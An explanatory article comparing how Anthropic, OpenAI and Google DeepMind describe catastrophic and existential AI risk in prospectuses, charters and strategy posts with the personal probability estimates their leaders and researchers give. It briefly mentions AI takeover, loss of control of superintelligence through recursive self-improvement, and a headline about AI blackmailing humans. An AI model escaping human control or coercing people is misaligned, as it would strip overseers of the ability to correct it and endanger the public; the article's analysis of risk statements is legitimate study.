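# What AI companies' official documents say about catastrophic risk, and the probability figures their executives give

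## Two kinds of statement about the same danger

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned for years that the technology could do great harm and, in the worst case, end humanity. They express these warnings in words, but some of their executives and employees have also given numerical estimates of the danger as their personal opinions.

Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of disaster at between 10% and 25%. In October 2026 the company published its prospectus, the document a business must give investors before it first sells shares to the public, which said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the two statements almost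 side by side, and only Amodei's includes a number. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Boston 25 News, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, quoted the same phrase, but none of them gave a probability from the company.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has also given a figure, estimating a greater than 10% probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic told investors that people had raised such worries "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Going by the press accounts, the company did not say how worried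 those people are.

Amodei's and Hubinger's numbers are personal figures, their own estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The prospectus is an institutional document, which a company publishes as its own. Neither Anthropic nor its two closest counterparts, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seems to have published an institutional probability, a number that the company itself stands behind.

### The three companies

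OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. After the restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft owned 27% (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Under the terms OpenAI announced, the Foundation kept the right to appoint the group's directors, so Gioino confuses shares with votes in treating the other 74% as control the Foundation gave up. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public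 in 2026*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it could be ready in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and gave its legal name as "Anthropic, PBC" in a June 2026 statement. That status obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, but buyers get little say in the company. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote, and a body called the Long-Term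 Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, builds the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company Alphabet is listed, and has no shares of its own to sell. Of the three, only Anthropic has had to write a prospectus as an AI company. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, which The Tech Portal reported was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price.

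### What the words cover

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths. Each company and each law sets its own minimum. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities, sets the minimum at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

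Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if billions of people lived on under it. Journalists tend to leave out the second half of the definition. The title of Nolan's article includes "human extinction", and the columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) also wrote that the company was warning of extinction, although the words he quoted were "catastrophic or existential risks to society".

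Extinction is one end of that phrase. At the other end, on the Californian definition, is an accident with a few dozen dead. Every existential disaster is also a catastrophe, and extinction is one kind of existential disaster, so the probabilities must come in this order:

P(extinction) ≤ P(existential disaster) ≤ P(catastrophe)

The gaps between the three could be very large, so a company that wanted to put a number on "catastrophic or existential risks" would first have to choose one of them.

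Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at or above human level on most cognitive or economically valuable work, but definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind researchers defined it as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Amodei dislikes the term and writes about "powerful AI" instead. The definition affects the probabilities because many of the warnings concern AGI and whatever comes after it. A person may be giving the chance of disaster if AGI arrives, or the chance of disaster overall. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of ending in disaster if it does. If disaster can come in no other way, their overall figure is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%,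 and they could honestly give either 20% or 16% when asked how likely doom is.

Such a figure is informally called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. Nolan explains it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but people also use it for comparable disasters, and often they state neither the event nor the time span. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) gave what looks like the same estimate as odds of more than 10% on human extinction, with no time span. That is a large omission, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk over a century is about 0.1% a year.

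### A probability for something that can happen only once

A figure like 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe can only be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. Anyone can check whether a roulette wheel has a 1 in 37 chance of stopping at zero by watching a few thousand spins, but there are no repeated trials for AI catastrophe.

Degrees of belief are usually defined in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is 10% likely would consider $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it happens. This works well for most one-off events, such as an election, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Financial markets have the same problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarked that the two perform identically if the company's technology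 kills everyone. The difference in their prices therefore doesn't show how likely buyers think that outcome is.

Another test is a forecaster's record. Of all the things a good forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten should happen. One common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. If AI never wipes out humanity, a person who said 10% scores 0.01, a person who said 25% scores 0.0625, and a person who said zero gets a perfect score of 0. If AI does wipe out humanity, no one will be left to score the forecasts, so any scores people see will favour the lowest estimate, however great the danger was.

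Survival would also be only weak evidence for one end of Amodei's range over the other. An estimate of 10% implies a 90% chance of survival, and an estimate of 25% implies a 75% chance. A listener who had trusted both equally at the start should afterwards favour the lower one by only about 55 to 45. Forecasts of disasters that leave survivors are easier to check, and this is another reason to say which disaster a figure refers to.

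The numbers do mean something, because people can be held to a figure in a way they can't be held to a word like "serious." Someone who says 10% ought to accept more sacrifice and delay to avoid the disaster than someone who says 0.1%, and others can point out when their conduct doesn't fit their figure. But somebody has to hold a degree of belief. Amodei clearly can, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a company with thousands of employees who disagree to hold one.

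### The documents

What companies publish about the danger depends a good deal on the kind of text and on who will read it. From the most general to the most specific, the main kinds are these:

- In a mission charter, a company states why it exists and what principles it means to follow, usually in a page or two, for its staff, its backers and the public.
- Strategy posts go on the company's website. The leadership uses them to explain to policymakers, journalists and possible recruits how it expects AI to develop and why the company is acting as it is.
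- A research paper is for other scientists. Employees argue in it, under their own names, how a danger could arise and which techniques might reduce it, so it can be unclear how far the company as a whole stands behind it.
- With a safety framework, a company lays down in advance which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do when they appear. Its own staff have to apply it, and regulators and outside evaluators read it to see whether they do.
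- A system card comes out with a particular model. The company reports there what its tests of that model found, for customers, developers and safety researchers.
- A prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares. The company must tell them, in a part called the risk factors, what could cost them their money.

Anthropic's prospectus is more specific about the investment than about the danger. The warnings quoted by Boston 25 News repeatedly mention events that "could adversely affect our business", ranging from the loss of key staff to harm on the scale of humanity. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS News, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the event is.

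Some texts fall between the personal and the institutional. Anthropic's founders wrote a letter to shareholders that forms part of the prospectus. On the day the shares began trading, the company also published a message signed by Amodei, in which "we" refers to the company. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

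### Two questions

A commitment binds the speaker to a definite act, so that failing to do it counts as breaking one's word. "We will pace" sounds like a commitment, but it leaves open how much confidence is enough and who decides. After a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A personal probability estimate commits nobody to anything by itself, so Amodei could say 25% tomorrow and 10% the day after without breaking a promise. A sentence about "existential risks" in a list of risk factors doesn't oblige the company to do anything about them either.

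It is also unclear why companies publish no probability of their own, since they have people willing to estimate one and already publish detailed numbers about what their models can do. Six weeks before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Semafor asked how the lawyers working on the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings would word the risk of their clients ending civilization. According to press accounts, the prospectus describes the risk with adjectives rather than percentages like those Amodei has given. Legal caution can be only part of the explanation, because the companies left the number out of their charters and strategy posts years before any of them had a prospectus to write.

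## What an executive's probability figure says

On 17 September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked Dario Amodei on a conference stage in Washington for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term, and that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). People have repeated the figure ever since, but it is hard to check because Amodei didn't say what would count as "really, really badly", or by when.

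### The parts of a probability claim

When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, viewers know which town and day she means. A probability of AI catastrophe likewise needs a specific event and time span. Listeners also need to know what the speaker takes for granted, such as that someone builds AGI, and whether the estimate already assumes people will work to prevent the catastrophe.

The meaning of an executive's probability figure usually depends most on which event it covers. When Amodei gave a figure of 25%, Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the same answer to cover threats to "societal systems" and badly misused AI as well. Amodei's comments two years earlier support the broader reading. In October 2023, on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett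 Show*, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at between 10% and 25%. He was adding together failures of the AI models, misuse by people or states, conflicts that AI provokes and a society that can't cope. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would count, even if most people survived. So his figure for extinction, if he has one, should be lower.

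TechRadar also quoted the other half of Amodei's 2025 answer, a "75% chance that things go really, really well". The two halves add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an outcome in between, such as mass unemployment without collapse. Amodei may have meant that every possible future falls into one of the two categories, but he was probably speaking loosely, since he was answering on stage.

A probability figure can vary widely depending on which outcome it covers. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way over the same ten years at 46%. A reporter could accurately have given either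 20% or 46% as his "p(doom)". Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of the crypto exchange FTX and an early investor in Anthropic, gave a similar but less careful answer in November 2026. He put the chance of extinction at about 25%, then said his answer could be anywhere from 20% to 60% depending on what people count as a catastrophe, according to Mint's *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*.

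Specialists can give contradictory estimates simply because the question changes. In a large 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. The median was 10% among others who were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second median should have been no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome.

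Time spans are even easier to mix up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, replied with an estimate for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* paraphrased Coxon as warning about the next decade too, which more than doubled his time span. A steady yearly risk that adds up to 10% by 2036 comes to a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger doesn't think the risk is steady and rates the risk from present models as low, so he would presumably put even less of it in the early years.

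His worry is "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", as he put it in a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He means AI far beyond human ability, produced by AI systems that build better AI systems. His figure of more than 10% has to allow for the chance that this doesn't happen by 2036. If he thought it had a 50% chance of happening by then, and saw no other way for AI to kill everyone, his estimate of the risk *given* superintelligence would be above 20%. Christiano recently gave only a conditional forecast. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His forecast can't be compared directly with the 10% figure,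 because it leaves out how likely he thinks it is that anyone will build superintelligence that way.

It is hardest to tell whether a figure already counts on safety work. Amodei took this up on CNN on 12 September 2026, when Anderson Cooper asked him about the probability that AI kills people. He said he "used to talk in that kind of way", but that "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice. He now prefers to say that the future forks. If the industry takes the right paths the chance of disaster is very low, and if it takes the wrong ones the chance is higher than 10%. In symbols:

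overall risk = q × g + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the chance that the industry takes the right path, g is the risk on that path and b is the risk on the wrong one. If, for illustration, g is 2% and b is 40%, someone who gives the industry a 79% chance of taking the right path gets an overall risk of 10%, and someone who gives it a 39% chance gets 25%. So two people could agree about the technology but give figures at opposite ends of Amodei's old range because they differ in how far they trust companies and governments.

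The fork makes the claim clearer in one way but vaguer in another, because Amodei didn't say how likely the wrong path is. As the head of one of the companies choosing the path, he should have some idea. He doesn't think going slower is always safer, and told CNN that if "we" go too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology and the probability of disaster will become very high. As recently as June 2026, he was still giving a probability of 10% to 25%, that time for the collapse of civilization, and saying that Anthropic's work lowers the risk, according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview. If he is right about Anthropic's work, the probability is lower with it than without it, but he gave only one range.

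Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported Hubinger's estimate as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had written more than 10%, and he did not mention safeguards in that sentence. The added condition changes the claim, because he presumably expects the world to have some safeguards, in which case his figure for a world without them would be higher.

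A speaker's figure may also draw on other people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in June 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had said three months earlier that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. When Hubinger's post caused a panic, Axios pointed to Hinton, Musk and Amodei to show that influential people in AI had held views like Hubinger's for years. That is fair, but Musk was repeating Hinton's figure, so the three names represent fewer than three independent estimates.

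### What the leaders have said

The table lists seven statements, oldest first, by people who run or co-founded the companies building the most advanced AI. "None" means the speaker gave none in the answer itself.

| Speaker | Date and place | Exact words | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011, written interview on the forum LessWrong | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within about a year of human-level AI | The question assumed "badly done" AI |
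| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023, *The Logan Bartlett Show* | "somewhere between 10 and 25%" | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilization | None | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024, Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ends humanity | None | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025, *Lex Fridman Podcast* | "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" | None defined | None | None |
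| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 17 September 2025, Axios summit | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Things going "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025, *MD Meets* | "Big enough to take seriously" | None defined | None | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September 2026, CNN | "some chance that things will go wrong. But it's not all that high" | Things going "wrong" | None | Depends on the path the industry takes |

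Legg's answer is the most complete of the seven and the oldest. He gave it when DeepMind was less than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. He insisted on specifying a time span, because extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years are very different predictions. He gave a range whose top is ten times its bottom, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. A range that wide is honest, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention.

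Hassabis refuses to give a number. He told Fridman that a p(doom) figure would imply a precision that isn't there. This is a good objection to "25%" if the speaker means 25 rather than 20 or 30, but a weaker one to a range, which is the ordinary way to show that an estimate is rough. His "non-zero" is almost uninformative, since it also covers a one in a billion chance. "Non-negligible" is more informative, and he called the thought of a risk that size sobering. In a February 2024 interview he described the risk as "worth researching really carefully", which is advice rather than an estimate.

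Altman's phrase has the same problem, because when everyone alive could die, a risk of one in a thousand is big enough to take seriously, and so is a risk of one in two. He had described the event more specifically in March 2023, when he told Fridman that there was "some chance" that AI would kill all humans, as its gravest critics predict, and that it was important to acknowledge this. He gave no figure then either. Of the heads of the three companies, only Amodei has put a percentage on the danger, and he now says he would rather not give one.

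None of the three seems to have given a new percentage in October or November 2026. Amodei still makes alarming predictions, but he now attaches dates to them instead of odds. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quoted him as expecting the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. The headline's "something terrifying could happen" goes further, since a system can have frightening abilities without anything terrible happening. On 25 November, in a post on X about whether people should hand decisions over to AI, Amodei conceded that limits on recursive self-improvement might be necessary and that it would not be safe to let Claude do it alone. He didn't say where the limit should be, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026).

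### Statements that carry a company's name

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of others signed, including Hinton, Legg and more than 100 professors of AI.

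The sentence is clear about the event but gives no probability, time span or condition, which is probably why so many people could agree to it. Someone who thinks extinction is 1% likely and someone who thinks it is 50% likely can both want preventing it to be a high global priority. The comparison with nuclear war doesn't imply a probability either, because the priority a danger deserves also depends on how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it.

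The signers signed as individuals, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign as companies. But the list gives each signer's job and employer, so Altman appears as the chief executive of OpenAI. Companies don't usually let their leaders use their titles to endorse an opinion that embarrasses the business, so it is reasonable to conclude that in 2023 all three were content for the public to know that their leaders took extinction seriously. It would be a stretch to infer from the signatures how likely those leaders thought extinction was.

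The September 2026 case did include a number, but the person who gave it did not run the company. On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly", and said both were "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were locked in a race because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

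Coxon gave no probability in the posts that the press quoted, but the anchor on PBS News Hour credited him with the 10% anyway. He claimed that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If that is true, public estimates are on the low side. Outsiders can't check this, but one colleague partly backed him up. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising increasingly capable AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reported that Coxon also told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

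Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then switched from "we" to "I" to give a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

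Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI *could* kill everyone, but spoke only for himself when he gave odds and a decade. He was answering a post about "the people building AI", so by "we" he may have meant researchers in general and not Anthropic. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* nevertheless summarised his post as a warning that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade, which attributes his personal timeframe to his employer.

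Anthropic neither endorsed nor rejected the figure, and International Business Times reported that the company declined to comment on the posts. State of AI took the silence to mean that events had moved faster than the company could respond. It argued against the popular theory that the episode was a publicity stunt, because no bank selling a company's shares wants the company's head of alignment to announce shortly before the sale that there is no plan. That argument seems right, though it doesn't explain why the silence lasted.

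Amodei, the closest thing to an official voice in the episode, gave CNN an interview four days after the resignation. He said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and that Coxon had been criticising the industry's pace rather than Anthropic. That last claim is hard to reconcile with "Neither company is acting responsibly". Amodei neither endorsed nor corrected Hubinger's figure, and his own description of the chance as "not all that high" could mean 10% or much less. When Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus later that month and reported its warnings alongside Hubinger's estimate, Anthropic again declined to comment, according to The Straits Times. In late November, a week after the shares began trading, AFP was still quoting Hubinger's "we" sentence and describing him as an Anthropic safety official.

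### Does a chief executive's figure belong to the company?

Hubinger is one employee among thousands. A figure is easier to attribute to the company when its chief executive gives it on stage.

There are good reasons to treat an executive's figure as more than a personal opinion. VandeHei wanted Amodei's estimate because Amodei runs Anthropic, and the audience would otherwise have had little interest in it. Amodei also has more influence than almost anyone over what the company does about the danger. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would not be reassured if he added that he was speaking personally.

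Chief executives also regularly make commitments for their companies in texts that look personal. Amodei announced in an essay on pacing AI development, written under his own name, that Anthropic was committing to let in outside evaluators. Altman replied from his own X account that "we will do the same", and readers understood "we" to mean OpenAI. Altman's "Our principles", which OpenAI published with his signature, is also both a personal and a company text. In the past three years, Anthropic doesn't seem to have said that Amodei's range is not the company's view.

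But in each of those cases the writer made the company the subject of the sentence. Amodei wrote "Anthropic is unilaterally committing", and Altman wrote "we will". When Amodei gives the odds of disaster, he says "I think", and he presumably knows the difference between speaking for himself and speaking for the company.

Treating an executive's figure as the company's position also leads to odd results. Amodei said 10–25% in 2023, 25% in September 2025 and 10–25% again in June 2026, and by September 2026 he was arguing against such figures altogether. If each of these was Anthropic's position, the company has changed its official estimate of a civilizational disaster three times, in interviews, without explaining any of the changes. Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, put his own p(doom) at 0–10% in July 2025, two months before Amodei said 25%. If only the chief executive's figure counts,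 Google DeepMind's position would be that the risk is "probably non-negligible", even though one of its founders once said it could be 50%.

On balance, Amodei's figure is his own estimate rather than Anthropic's. It is good evidence of what the most powerful person at Anthropic believed when he gave it, and the company has been willing to let the public hear it. Anthropic adopted the underlying warning by putting it in its prospectus, but it has not adopted the number. If the board replaced Amodei with someone who put the risk at 2%, the press would report that Anthropic had a new chief executive, not that it had lowered its estimate.

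## OpenAI's Charter and its later statements of principle

Altman has called the danger "big enough to take seriously", and OpenAI's official statements of principle are no more exact. The oldest, the Charter of April 2018, includes a probability, but it is of someone building AGI, not of a catastrophe.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with no products to sell when it published the Charter, a page of principles on sharing the benefits of AI, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. The Charter says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages another's affairs, such as a trustee, to put that person's interests before their own. The directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so OpenAI was claiming to put humanity's interests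 above those of its funders. The duty is hard to apply because humanity can't tell OpenAI what it wants, and in practice OpenAI decides what humanity's interests are.

The Charter's most specific promise is about racing. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

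The reasoning is that when two laboratories are level, either one would fall behind if it spent an extra six months on testing. If one stops competing and helps the other, the other can spend those six months testing without falling behind.

In the Charter's phrase "a better-than-even chance of success", "success" means building AGI. Readers familiar with the p(doom) debate could easily mistake the phrase for an estimate of the chance of disaster. The trigger for OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it would be the same whether OpenAI thought AGI had a one in a thousand chance of ending in disaster or a one in three chance. OpenAI only had to believe that racing makes disaster more likely, which it could do without estimating the probability of disaster.

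OpenAI didn't name anyone to make the estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed this out in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), where he asked who decides whether a project has a better-than-even chance, what counts as AGI, and which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but it would be biased towards answering no, because a yes would require it to give up its business. Its rival would have the opposite bias, because claiming to be close could turn OpenAI from a competitor into a helper. OpenAI also can't see most of the evidence, because laboratories keep their unreleased models secret.

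OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, once settled who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. For years Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports, the two companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to earn the earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The $100 billion test is a strange definition of AGI, but it shows that OpenAI could write down a test when a partner's money depended on it,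 which it doesn't seem to have done for the Charter.

### Has the trigger already gone off?

In 2026 an essayist argued that, under its own charter, OpenAI should stop competing and help a rival that was ahead. According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, Altman's predictions had moved closer until they put AGI roughly two years away, and OpenAI's main GPT models trailed those of Anthropic and Google in the public rankings.

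The argument shows well how far OpenAI has moved from its founding ideals, but it doesn't quite establish that the Charter's condition has been met. Altman's forecast is about when AGI will arrive, while the condition is about one particular project getting there before OpenAI. If there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three companies are equally likely to be first, each has a 20% chance of being first, which is well short of meeting the condition. The clause might therefore never apply to anyone in a close race, even though a close race is what OpenAI was worried about in 2018.

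The rankings are weak evidence too, because they compare products already released and their order changes every few months. The rival must also be "safety-conscious". Anthropic would be the natural candidate, but Coxon, who had worked at both companies, wrote that neither was acting responsibly.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the essay. The closest it came was on 3 September 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a briefing on its new model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was AGI, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right, OpenAI got there first and the clause no longer applies. But OpenAI did not show that Astra meets the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches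 noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the odds of AGI arriving within two years if it is defined that way.

### Operating as if the risks are existential

In February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond". OpenAI wrote that some people in the AI field consider the risks of AGI fictitious and that it would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential".

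This is an operating assumption, a policy that someone adopts in place of an estimate. People who handle guns, for example, treat every gun as if it were loaded, without working out the probability that it is. Most of the guns are probably empty, but the rule makes sense because the precaution takes almost no effort and a mistake can kill someone.

The same reasoning works with numbers. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p, then it is worth taking when

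p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a delay costs a company $1 billion and would prevent a disaster counted as a $1,000 trillion loss, the delay is worth it at any probability of disaster above one in a million. Two executives who put the risk at 1% and 25% can therefore both vote for it without agreeing on the risk, which is an advantage for a company whose staff disagree. But outsiders learn only that the company puts the risk above some threshold, which could be tiny.

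OpenAI's version is also vaguer than the gun rule. "Existential" describes how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could call the risk existential. OpenAI must have meant something like "as if there were a serious chance". It can't have meant that it would act as if disaster were certain, because then it would have to stop building AGI, and it wrote in the same text that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable.

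OpenAI made two commitments without specifying what they require. It promised "more caution than many users would like", which nobody can check without knowing how much caution users would like. It also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for releasing models if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but did not describe what a shift would look like.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the harms from AI could range from effects on one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", which is close to the definition of an existential disaster, but it again gave no probability. It also wrote that being able "to quantify risks effectively guides research direction and prioritization". This was about tests of what models can do, so OpenAI wasn't promising an estimate of the overall danger, but it clearly doesn't object on principle to measuring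 risk.

The 2025 post also makes the Charter's clause harder to apply. OpenAI explained that it used to think of AGI as a single moment and now thinks of it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which makes it unclear when a project is two years away from AGI.

### What became of the promises

"Planning for AGI and beyond" is more concrete about audits, investors' returns and control by the nonprofit.

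On audits, OpenAI wrote that it was "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and that it would go into more detail later in 2023. This is a view about what companies should do, slightly short of a promise to do it. OpenAI used outside testers for some of its models in the following years. On 16 November 2026, three years and nine months after the post, it announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot is a serious, though late, attempt at outside scrutiny, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

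OpenAI no longer caps its investors' returns. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited what investors could earn, and Microsoft's share of future profits was limited to 100 times its initial investment, according to *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, a Mint article by Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. In 2023, OpenAI said the cap removed an incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a company with no cap on shareholders' returns. It converted in October 2025. By OpenAI's own reasoning, the company now has a stronger incentive to take catastrophic risks than it had in 2023, and it doesn't seem to have explained what replaced the cap.

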